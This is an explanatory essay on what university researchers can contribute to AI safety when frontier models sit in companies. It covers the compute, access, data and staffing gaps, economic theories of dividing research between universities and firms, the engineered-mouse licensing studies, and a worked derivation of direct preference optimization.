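# The role of university research in AI safety when frontier models sit in companies

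## What companies hold and universities lack

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (making a system pursue what its developers and users intend), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and the study of models in everyday use. Many people trained for this work are in universities, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build and run the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, and decide who else may look inside them. If only companies can build and fully inspect these models, what can universities still do about their safety?

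A university group may lack chips, access to a frontier model, data on how people use it, or the staff to do the research. Given time, funding can buy chips, but it cannot buy access to a model's internals if the company that owns the model refuses.

### How a language model works and who can open it

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, the developer feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Leading models train on tens of trillions of word pieces, in runs that can exceed 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the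 field.

A further round of training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on sample conversations, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and on tasks with checkable results. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests comes largely from this round. Fine-tuning is further training of the same general kind on a smaller set of examples. It costs a fraction of what the original training did, as Saurabh Bagchi, a computer engineer at Purdue University, points out in Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*

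Whoever holds a model's weights can run, alter and inspect it. Only the developer holds the weights of a closed model. Everyone else has black-box access, which means they can only send text through an app or a programming interface (API) and read the output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. This gives researchers white-box access, which means they can read and change the weights and the activity inside the model. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted. Publishing the weights does not reveal how a model was trained. Developers released open-source training code for only four of the 95 models and withheld it for 80, so even an outsider who has the weights usually cannot trace how the model came to behave as it does.

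### Computing power

Universities used to build large models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter for computing power among models of the same period. Academic labs produced around 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers produced about 81% in 2022. Meanwhile, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months. Training at that scale also requires engineers who can keep a big cluster of chips working, and few university departments employ any.

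Since then the academic share has fallen close to zero. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier edition of the AI Index, which counted 15 notable models from academia and 51 from industry in 2023. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 87 from industry, five from companies and universities together, two from other bodies and one from academia alone. These counts include notable models of every size, so they do not continue Besiroglu's series, but they suggest that universities now produce few of the smaller notable models either.

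Klyman and colleagues at Stanford estimated at the end of 2024 that companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power as universities. Harvard had announced a purchase of 384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available for AI. Princeton was buying 300 and the University of Texas at Austin 600. These orders put the three among the best-equipped universities in the world. In the week of Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. Academics who had any access to graphics chips typically had between one and eight.

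Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The unit rates each chip by its peak arithmetic speed relative to an H100 (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The estimates are rough, and OpenAI's could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.2 million. The central estimate for OpenAI is about 2,900 times the 600 chips that Texas ordered.

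That ratio overstates the research gap somewhat. About half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to serving customers, and universities have bought more chips since 2024. New York's university consortium, Empire AI, is a $500 million scheme, but its third phase is not expected to open until late summer 2028, according to University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026 alone.

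Universities are also held back by the power supply in their buildings. A rack of current AI chips can draw 60 to 100 kilowatts, while racks in a typical campus data center draw 5 to 15, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus*. Universities can rent chips instead of rewiring, but renting is still expensive. *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023), a survival guide for academics in AI, gives the example of an agent that learned to craft a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft. Training it took nine days on 720 chips, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and most experiments fail the first time.

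The shortage affects some universities more than others, and talk of what "universities" can do in AI often refers to only a few dozen rich ones. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) call the gap between large technology firms and non-elite universities the "compute divide". They compared 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences with an estimate of what would have happened without the turn to deep learning in 2012. The world's top 50 universities published about 40 more papers a year at each major AI conference than estimated, while universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer.

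If chips were the only issue, I think safety research would suffer less than the ratios suggest, because much of it examines models that somebody else has already paid to train. Academics have moved toward this kind of work. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But researchers who study other people's models can examine only what the developers release.

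### Access to the models

Staff at a frontier company, or at least some of them, can do several things with a closed model that an outsider with an ordinary account cannot:

- work with models before release, which puts them months ahead of the public;
- read the model's internal activity while it answers, and so check whether the reasons it writes down match the computation that produced the answer;
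- retrain it freely, for instance to remove its refusals and find out what it could do without them;
- compare copies saved at different points in training to find out when a behavior appeared, then repeat one stage with a single thing changed;
- see the training data and code, along with the hidden instructions and filters that surround the product, and know exactly which version they are testing.

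*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post about jobs at frontier labs, names three kinds of research that gain most from access to frontier models. One is testing a model's dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards against them, for a specific threat. Another is building "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw on which researchers can try out safety techniques. The third is scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Some of this work depends on access more than the rest. A university group can build a model organism from open weights, but it can test a company's unreleased model only if the company grants access.

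Open-weight models are also better stand-ins for closed frontier models than they used to be. Since January 2026 they have trailed the closed frontier by about four months, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A model four months behind is usually good enough for studying how language models in general respond to some kind of training, but not for determining whether the safeguards on a particular closed product hold.

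Access to the best models varies inside AI companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Still, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, notes in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers believe they need a job in industry to work on those models.

### Records of real use

A company that runs a chatbot can keep the conversations and use them to see what people ask, what the model answers, whether people come back with the same problem, and how all of this changes when a new version replaces the old one. OpenAI alone serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI.

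The logs help safety researchers measure how often a harm occurs. A researcher with an ordinary account can show that a chatbot will encourage a delusion if the user leads it there, but it is very hard to establish from outside the company whether this happens to ten people a week or a hundred thousand. Open weights don't help, because a downloaded model comes with no record of how people have used it. Academics can ask people to share their chats, and some public collections exist, but volunteers are a poor sample of all users, and people harmed by a chatbot may be the least willing to volunteer.

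The gap in data is harder to measure than the gap in chips. When Ahmed and Wahed listed proprietary data among the firms' advantages in 2020, they meant training data. That shortage has eased a little, and Bagchi, in Communications of the ACM, points to free public datasets and the modest amounts of data that fine-tuning needs. Universities still lack the companies' logs of user conversations. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cite evidence that company research concentrates on alignment and testing before release and gives less support to problems that appear in use, such as bias. If that is right, the researchers most interested in harms during use often lack the logs they need to study them. Companies do have a legitimate reason to withhold these logs, since users didn't expect academics to read their conversations.

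### People

Klyman and colleagues recount that new AI PhDs were as likely to take a university job as a company one in 2011, but that nearly 70% chose companies by 2020. According to Stanford HAI, the share going to companies in the United States and Canada peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% by 2024 (63% if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, out of work or in other posts). The share fell because the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145 over those two years, while the number going to companies barely changed, from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI concludes that these figures cast doubt on the idea of a "brain drain".

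They challenge it for new graduates up to 2024, but professors may be a different case. Zhang Yaqi's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology outlet The Information, lists academics who left for AI labs during the year, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both joined Meta in July. In the same summary, Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply and that he expected most colleagues now on leave at the labs to stay there. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports that Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, voiced her concern in September. None of these accounts gives a rate of departure.

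Pay is part of the explanation. Klyman and colleagues compare an average of $113,000 a year for an American computer science professor with $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. Bagchi thinks people exaggerate how badly off academics are, since AI salaries have risen and many professors also work part-time for companies. He concedes that these professors are often not free to discuss the company's weaknesses. Gonzalez puts more weight on equipment. He said a professor who has used industry's machines would find it very hard to go back to working with a few students and hardly any machines.

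Some academics have considered moving to the labs and decided against it. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving universities, including their own, Stanford and the University of Texas, for what they call the "Silicon Tower". They fear that society will lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. They add that at OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor by the median researcher, so those who leave may gain speed as well as money and chips.

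### What universities might be for

One answer is that universities should supply the critics. Bagchi ranks the freedom to publish above every material advantage that companies have, because academics build their reputations by finding flaws in products, while employees who find them make trouble for their employers. A former OpenAI employee gave some support for this, telling Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this review affected which projects people took on. Chesterman and Loy want universities to stop competing at the frontier and instead judge research, keep reliable records and counterbalance private interests. The case is attractive because finding a flaw in a model takes far fewer chips than building it. But it does take access, and a critic who depends on a company for access or funds is less free than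 Bagchi's description implies.

Klyman and colleagues look to universities for early ideas. They write that academics invented nearly all of the core technologies behind AI, including AlexNet, the University of Toronto image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Togelius and Yannakakis give a reason to expect this to continue. A company loses money on ideas that fail, so its researchers try what will probably work, while a small academic group is freer to pursue long shots. Deep learning came from people who kept working on neural networks despite good theoretical reasons to stop. But these successes date from a time when research needed less computing power. Ten years before Togelius and Yannakakis wrote, a decent desktop computer was enough to compete with the best, and they admit that language is very hard to study below a certain scale. If a safety method works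 only in a frontier model, university researchers may never be able to test it fairly.

Even with far fewer chips than companies have, universities would still matter for training researchers, because companies hire the people they teach. Governments hire them too, and need staff who can find the flaws in a company's safety claims. Gonzalez described a healthy arrangement in which professors spend time in industry and teach their students what they learned there, but he doubts that it will last. Klyman and colleagues worry that universities will have less to teach if students can learn how powerful systems work only by taking a company job.

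Some people think universities are too slow to matter much. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay Hobbhahn likened to three years in any other field. Adam Gleave, founder of the research group FAR.AI, said that academic computer science does not have the structure to support frontier-scale training. PhD students need several first-author papers, as Togelius and Yannakakis explain, but a large project ties up many people for years on a paper with only one first author. For someone who expects human-level AI within two years, a six-year doctorate is an odd choice for working on its safety, and nonprofits such as Apollo now offer an alternative.

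Part of this complaint is out of date, since machine learning researchers of every kind now post their papers online before review. Transformer responds that peer review and long training, though slow, earn scientists a public trust that a forum post does not. That trust matters more when the audience is a regulator than when it is a fellow engineer. How much delay matters also depends on the finding. A report on a flaw in one version of a chatbot loses most of its value when the company replaces that version, while a better training method, or a discovery about how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, can still be useful several models later.

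## Why universities and companies do different research

Since the 1950s, economists have studied how universities and companies divide up research. Much of their work treats the division as useful. The freedom that lets academics pursue risky ideas also makes them unreliable at finishing a product, so a country may benefit from having both academic and company researchers.

An innovation system is the set of companies, universities, public bodies and rules that together produce and spread new technology. According to Bengt-Åke Lundvall's *National systems of innovation* (2022), the economist Christopher Freeman first wrote of a "national innovation system" in a 1982 working paper for the OECD. The OECD's *National Innovation Systems* (1997) collects later definitions. Freeman's covers public and private institutions whose "activities and interactions initiate, import, modify and diffuse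 new technologies". Lundvall's covers both the production and the use of new, economically useful knowledge. Richard Nelson's is narrower and counts institutions whose interactions determine how well a nation's firms innovate. Safety research fits Nelson's definition awkwardly, since a finding that keeps a dangerous product off the market helps the public without helping any firm to innovate.

All these definitions stress the links between institutions. The OECD argued that research spending and patent counts explain little by themselves, because countries also differ in how well knowledge moves between institutions through joint projects, publications or people changing jobs. Similarly, a safety method that works well in a university can fail because it never reaches a company that runs a large AI model.

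### Copying, credit and the ability to learn

An early argument for public research comes from Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. A company that makes a basic discovery pays the whole cost, but its rivals can often use the result for free, so companies do less basic research than society would want. The argument applies fairly strongly to AI safety. If one company works out how to stop its models from deceiving people, competitors can copy the method from the published paper, and many of the people it protects will never have been customers of any AI company.

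This explains why governments should pay for such research, but not why they should pay universities rather than company laboratories to do it. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave part of the answer in 1994, when they described how academic science rewards researchers. Whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit, and other scientists then judge its worth by reviewing and citing it. Academics therefore have a selfish reason to disclose what they find, whereas a company may profit for years from keeping a result secret.

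Companies still have to understand what academics publish. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a firm must already do related research to recognize and use outside knowledge, an ability they called "absorptive capacity". On this view, a company needs its own safety team to use safety research from universities. If it closed that team and relied on academic papers, it would soon have nobody who could tell which papers mattered.

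In *Links and Impacts*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002) used a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey of managers at American industrial laboratories to examine how public research reaches companies. In 26 of 34 manufacturing industries, at least half of the managers rated one or more fields of public research as at least moderately important to their work, according to the journal publisher's summary, *IMPACT OF PUBLIC RESEARCH PERVASIVE ACROSS MANUFACTURING SECTOR, SAYS MANAGEMENT SCIENCE STUDY* (INFORMS, 2002). But projects rarely began at universities. About 90% of managers named customers as a source of new projects, and 74% named their own factories.

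*Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D* (Walsh, 2001) reports that managers at manufacturing firms learned about public research mainly by reading papers, followed by talking with academics, and then through conferences and consulting. Patents and licenses ranked near the bottom except in the drug industry. Large firms and start-ups made the most use of public research. This is encouraging for AI safety academics, because their papers are free and the companies they want to reach employ people who read them. But the survey is more than 30 years old, and the manufacturers' laboratories could usually buy the materials that an academic paper described. It does not cover cases where companies have materials that academics lack, such as frontier models.

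### Freedom against direction

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) ask whether universities would still have a purpose if copying were not a problem and a company could buy and fully own an idea at any stage of its development. They conclude that universities would, because academics choose their own work and will accept lower pay to do so.

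In their theory, a line of research has a fixed number of stages and yields a product worth V only if every stage succeeds. If any stage fails, the line is worth nothing. A scientist who works on the prescribed step succeeds with probability p. If the scientist works on something else, such as a more interesting related puzzle, the line cannot advance. Nobody knows which a scientist will prefer until that scientist has examined the idea closely. The scientist will prefer the prescribed step with probability α.

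A university lets its scientists choose what to work on and pays them R, what they could earn in another profession. A company decides what they work on. It might like to promise them freedom in exchange for lower pay, but they would not believe it, because the manager will always want the profitable work done once they have signed. A scientist who has to do the less attractive work loses enjoyment worth z in money. The scientist expects this to happen with probability 1 − α, and so asks a company for R + (1 − α)z.

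Let Π stand for the value of completing the current stage. At the last stage Π is simply V, and at any earlier stage it is whatever the rest of the line is worth. The expected returns from one scientist are then:

- in a university, αpΠ − R;
- in a company, pΠ − R − (1 − α)z.

The company does better whenever pΠ is greater than z. Each success brings the product nearer and so raises Π, while z stays the same. Once a line of research is valuable enough to suit a company, it therefore suits a company at every later stage. The best arrangement may start the research in a university and move it to a company, but never the reverse. Aghion and colleagues prove that this holds even if some stages are much harder than others.

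Suppose, for example, that the product is worth 100 and the chance of success at each stage is 0.5. Academics work on the prescribed step 70% of the time, so a university's chance of success at each stage is 0.35. A stage costs 1 in a university and 4 in a company. The calculation starts at the last stage because the value of an early success depends on the value of the stages that follow.

| Stage | Value of success | University | Company | Better place |
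|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 0.35 × 100 − 1 = 34 | 0.5 × 100 − 4 = 46 | Company |
| Second to last | 46 | 0.35 × 46 − 1 = 15.1 | 0.5 × 46 − 4 = 19 | Company |
| Third to last | 19 | 0.35 × 19 − 1 = 5.65 | 0.5 × 19 − 4 = 5.5 | University |
| Fourth to last | 5.65 | 0.35 × 5.65 − 1 = 0.98 | 0.5 × 5.65 − 4 = −1.18 | University |

These costs imply that z is 10, so a company should take over once success is worth more than 20. Little would be lost if a company did the third-to-last stage. But a company would lose money on the fourth-to-last stage, so it would never start the line. A university could start it and still make a small gain. If the line had a fifth stage, even the university would lose money, and the research would need a funder with some motive other than the value of the product.

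The point of transfer depends heavily on V, the value of the product. If V rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the company should do the last six stages instead of the last two. Some of the movement of AI research into companies may have an innocent explanation, which is that directing scientists toward AI products at an earlier stage became profitable as those products became more valuable.

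Companies can also take over research too early. A university might sell an idea as soon as any firm will bid for it, and the firm may then put fewer scientists on the problem because they cost it more than they cost the university. Aghion and colleagues give an example of a line of research with eight stages, in which academics cost nothing. The line succeeds 7.8% of the time if the university sells at the best point, after three stages, but 4.4% of the time if it sells as early as it can, after one.

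Aghion and colleagues first assume that an academic who leaves the prescribed step produces nothing, then allow that such an academic may sometimes open a new line of research. A company has no use for a new line that is many stages from a product, so it keeps its scientists on the original task. The possibility of new lines therefore strengthens the case for universities. In the worked example, the second-to-last stage should stay in the university if an academic who leaves the prescribed step can be expected to start new lines worth more than 13.

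Some companies give their researchers some freedom. 3M and Google, for example, at one time let certain employees spend a day a week on their own projects. Aghion and colleagues explain this by supposing that managers must spend effort to find out which work is best. In their model, managers spend more of that effort as research gets closer to a product, so a company's scientists should lose freedom as their research becomes valuable. The internal review of papers that a former OpenAI employee described would fit this pattern, but it is a single account and could easily have other explanations.

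### Wages and chips

The weakest part of the theory is its assumption about how much pay scientists will give up for freedom. Aghion and colleagues rely on a study by Scott Stern, who compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found that jobs offering more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. The worked example assumes a much larger gap. The gap matters because a university that gets 70% as much on-task work from its scientists as a company does must cost less than 70% as much. Otherwise, it won't be the better choice at any stage worth doing. If companies pay 25% more than universities, academics have to be on task more than 80% of the time.

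Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern could observe only scientists who were willing to consider both kinds of job. Others would not work for a company at any ordinary salary, so only a university can hire them. Companies must also pay managers to direct the research. These points are reasonable, but they make the true pay gap hard to measure. Part of the roughly threefold gap that Klyman and colleagues reported between professors and company researchers must come from companies bidding against each other for scarce staff rather than from researchers' dislike of taking orders. The reported gap may therefore overstate how much less universities can pay and still hire researchers.

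AI research also needs chips, which cost a university at least as much as they cost a company. Suppose computing adds 6 to the cost of each stage in the worked example, for both the university and the company. The university's cost rises from 1 to 7 and the company's from 4 to 10. The university now does 70% as much on-task work for 70% of the cost, so it no longer has an advantage. If computing costs more than 6, the university beats the company only at stages that lose money in both places. Cheap academic labor is therefore a large advantage in a study that runs on a few chips, but worth almost nothing in a large training run.

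If this is right, only the cheap early stages of AI research belong in universities, whereas a simple reading of the theory would put all the early stages there. Public funding for computing changes a university's budget but not the comparison, because the public still pays for the chips.

### The engineered mice

Aghion and Dewatripont later worked with Fiona Murray, Julian Kolev and Scott Stern to test a related idea in research using laboratory mice. If academics are useful because they choose their own direction, they should explore more widely when they have access to other people's tools. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2009) adds this to the theory as a probability ϕ (phi) that an academic who dislikes the prescribed step will take up a neighboring line of research instead. This raises the chance of working on a useful step from α to α + (1 − α)ϕ. In the worked example, setting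 ϕ to 0.5 raises the university's return at the third-to-last stage from 5.65 to about 7.1.

In the 1980s biologists learned to alter particular genes in mice, which let them study what a gene does or breed animals prone to a human disease. The three most important methods were all patented. Mario Capecchi's group at the University of Utah created "knock-out" mice by disabling chosen genes. Philip Leder at Harvard created the OncoMouse by inserting genes that made mice susceptible to cancer. The chemical company DuPont developed Cre-lox, which can switch off a gene in one tissue and leave it working elsewhere. Utah never enforced its patent against other scientists, but DuPont, which had paid for some of Leder's work, controlled the patents on both OncoMouse and Cre-lox and enforced them.

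DuPont required any institution that wanted to use the mice to sign a license. The license obliged scientists to report their progress to the company every year and restricted them from passing mice to colleagues. It also gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial product that came from the research. Few institutions signed. Scientists could engineer an equivalent mouse themselves, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent. Some shared mice informally against their universities' advice, and people who had made a Cre-lox mouse often asked to be coauthors in return for supplying it. In 1992 the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit in Maine that breeds and distributes research mice, defied DuPont and offered OncoMice without a license, but it did not offer Cre-lox mice.

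The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox in July 1998 and on OncoMouse a year later. The Jackson Laboratory could then send either kind of mouse to academics, who only had to complete a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont gave up its claims on academic research but kept its commercial rights. NIH's announcement of the second deal, *OncoMouse® Agreement*, says the company could still get "appropriate value from commercial applications".

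The agreements had changed access to only some mice, so Murray and colleagues could compare papers on those mice with papers on others. Scientists who create a new mouse publish a paper about it, and others who use the mouse normally cite that paper. The team collected 2,171 such papers from 1987 to 1998. The agreements affected 130 of them, 28 on Cre-lox mice and 102 on OncoMice. The comparison group was 1,895 papers on knock-out mice and 146 on mice with natural mutations, which scientists could obtain easily throughout. The team tested whether yearly citations to the affected papers rose relative to the comparison group, after allowing for the age of each paper, the calendar year and lasting differences between papers.

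Citations to the affected papers rose by about 30%. After a two-year allowance for publication delays, the increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. Citations rose 27% for papers on OncoMice and 47% for papers on Cre-lox mice, which had been harder to get.

Most of the additional work came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had cited it was too small to distinguish from chance. To judge whether the research itself was new, the team looked at the keywords a database assigned to each citing paper. Keywords never before linked to that mouse became 26% more common, while familiar ones showed no clear change. Without the agreements, one would expect new keywords to become rarer, since research on a given mouse tends to cover the same ground over time.

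The two agreements had different effects, and the difference may be the most useful result for AI. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations more than doubled in basic science journals and did not change in applied journals. After the OncoMouse agreement, citations rose 57% in applied journals, with no clear change in basic ones. Academics could already get OncoMice from the Jackson Laboratory, so the OncoMouse agreement mainly removed DuPont's claim on anything they might develop. The Cre-lox agreement removed both DuPont's claim and the shortage of mice.

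The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because the Cre-lox results rest on only 28 papers. Murray and colleagues argue that scientists could not have predicted when the agreements would come, but *Managing Innovation*, an article on the licensing of research tools, reports four years of negotiations before the OncoMouse deal. The team found no rise in citations before the agreements, although its year-by-year estimates are imprecise. When it allowed the affected papers to follow their own trend, the immediate jump in citations shrank to about 15%, with further growth of roughly 5% a year (Aghion 2016, *ÉCONOMIE DE LA SCIENCE*, lecture slides). A gradual rise makes sense if new lines of research take time to develop.

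The published version of the study, by Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016), found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. This suggests that having to share does not discourage scientists from making mice with an existing method, but it cannot show whether a company would still have paid to develop Cre-lox if it had known in 1985 that academics would one day get it for almost nothing.

The mice also allow a more direct comparison of universities and companies. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (2010), Aghion and the same colleagues track the papers and patents that built on the knock-out and Cre-lox methods. Academics and other public researchers wrote nearly all the papers, and kept writing them for years. Company patents rose quickly and then fell, which the article compares to a gold rush. Some of the drop may come from the data, which include only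 granted patents and so miss later applications still awaiting a decision. The contrast otherwise fits the theory, though companies publish less than universities in most fields, partly because of secrecy.

### From mice to AI models

University research can come after a company's work as well as before it. The Carnegie Mellon survey found that public research helped companies finish existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that universities never work at a later stage than companies. DuPont invented the Cre-lox method for engineering mice, and academics then used it for basic research. Similarly, companies build and sell language models before most academics can study them. Treating a finished product as the start of a new line of research can explain some of this. But then the stage of a project gives little guidance about whether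 a university or a company should do it, and it matters more which of them needs the other's tools.

The study also measures citations rather than benefits such as better health. Scientists who could not get a Cre-lox mouse in 1995 worked on something else, and the study does not show whether that was worse. If some of them later switched from knock-out mice to Cre-lox mice, the comparison group lost citations that the affected group gained, which would exaggerate the effect. The exaggeration is probably small because there were many more knock-out papers. In AI safety, the gap between papers and benefits could well be larger, because papers on a model's flaws are of little use if its developer fixes none of them.

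The comparison between mice and models is weakest on physical possession. A laboratory that receives a pair of mice can breed them, keep the strain for years and let other scientists repeat its experiments on it, all without DuPont's continued cooperation. An academic with black-box access to a closed model has no copy to keep, and the company can alter the model, limit the account or retire the version under study. Handing over the weights would remove this dependence, but it would create risks that DuPont never faced, because stolen or leaked weights could help a competitor, or let someone strip out the safeguards or attack a computer network. Open-weight models are much more like the mice, so the mouse results should apply better to them than to closed models.

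### Predictions for safety research

Companies will probably concentrate on safety work that soon improves a product, such as filters for dangerous requests or training that makes a chatbot more reliable, and assign more people to it as their products become more valuable. Universities are probably more likely than companies to produce early ideas and odd findings that nobody assigned them to look for, mostly where experiments are cheap. Their share of the work is likely to shrink as computing costs rise.

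Companies will also tend to do less research than the public needs, for the reason Nelson and Arrow gave. Suppose the finished product in the worked example is a safety method worth 100 to the public but only 20 to the company, because most of the people it protects pay the company nothing. The company expects to gain 6 from the last stage (0.5 × 20 − 4) and to lose 1 on the stage before it (0.5 × 6 − 4), so it will wait until the method is one stage from completion. Either universities have to take the work further than they would an ordinary invention, or someone has to pay the company to start sooner.

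Wider access to models should help newcomers most, and the kind of research they do should depend on which barrier is removed. If AI research follows the same pattern as the research on mice, letting outsiders study a model that was previously closed to them will mainly produce basic research into how such models work. Removing restrictions on a model they can already use, such as a company's right to approve publications, will mainly produce applied research, including tools that others can build on.

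The theory leaves out critics, whom Bagchi regards as the best reason to have universities. In every version, successful research makes the product more valuable, and the only question is who can do the research at the lowest cost. But a study that finds a serious flaw may make the product less valuable to its owner. A manager who sets scientists' tasks can choose not to commission that study, or can keep the result private, as a drug company might with a disappointing trial. Testing a finished chatbot for dangerous behavior is late-stage work, so under the theory the company should do it, even though the company has the most to lose from a bad result.

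## Direct preference optimization: an alignment method from a university group

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much simpler way to train chatbots on people's preferences than companies were using. The six authors worked at Stanford and trained no model with more than 6 billion weights. Fourteen months later, Meta reported using their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), on a model with 405 billion weights. The case fits the theory that universities supply early ideas where experiments cost little, except that the academics were improving something a company had already built.

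### The standard method

In 2023 the standard way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had been adapting to language models since 2019. In the first of its three phases, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good answers to produce the reference model.

Next, the reference model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. This step assumes a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

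probability that a person prefers A = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, and the Stanford method relies on this.

The last phase is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, the model can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, because the reward model learned only from ordinary answers. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drift. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model. The goal is to maximize

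average reward − β × average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

with both averages taken over answers the trained model writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. A larger β keeps it closer.

Most developers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this phase. PPO takes a lot of compute because the model keeps writing new answers during training, and a lot of memory because it also requires a reward model, a reference model and usually a fourth network that predicts rewards. It is also sensitive to its settings. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Nathan Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the Stanford paper appeared. Most open models that people called "aligned" had been through only the first phase.

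### Removing the reward model

The derivation starts from a result that earlier work on reinforcement learning had already established. For any reward r, the model that best meets the goal above is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. If β is 1, the best model gives the first answer a probability of 73%. If β is 0.5, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is smaller, and that probability rises to 88%.

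π* is best because the goal can be rewritten as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical. The formula for π* had been hard to use, though, because computing Z(x) means summing over every text the model could write.

The Stanford group turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

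r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Apart from the last term, an answer's reward is now just β times the logarithm of how much likelier the best model makes it than the reference model does. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels when a person compares two answers to one prompt. Write y_w for the answer the person chose and y_l for the one they rejected. The probability of that choice is σ(m), where

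m = β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

The last step is to put the model being trained in place of π* and adjust its weights until the choices people actually made become probable. For each pair, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(m).

Direct preference optimization needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. The model does not generate new answers during training, and the loss function can be written in a few lines of code.

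The table shows the calculation for one pair of answers, with β at 0.1, the paper's default. The second and third columns give the change in the natural logarithm of each answer's probability since training began.

| Case | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | m | σ(m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Training succeeds | +3 | −7 | 0.1 × (3 + 7) = 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
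| Training goes wrong | −5 | +5 | 0.1 × (−5 − 5) = −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Both answers become rarer | −5 | −15 | 0.1 × (−5 + 15) = 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

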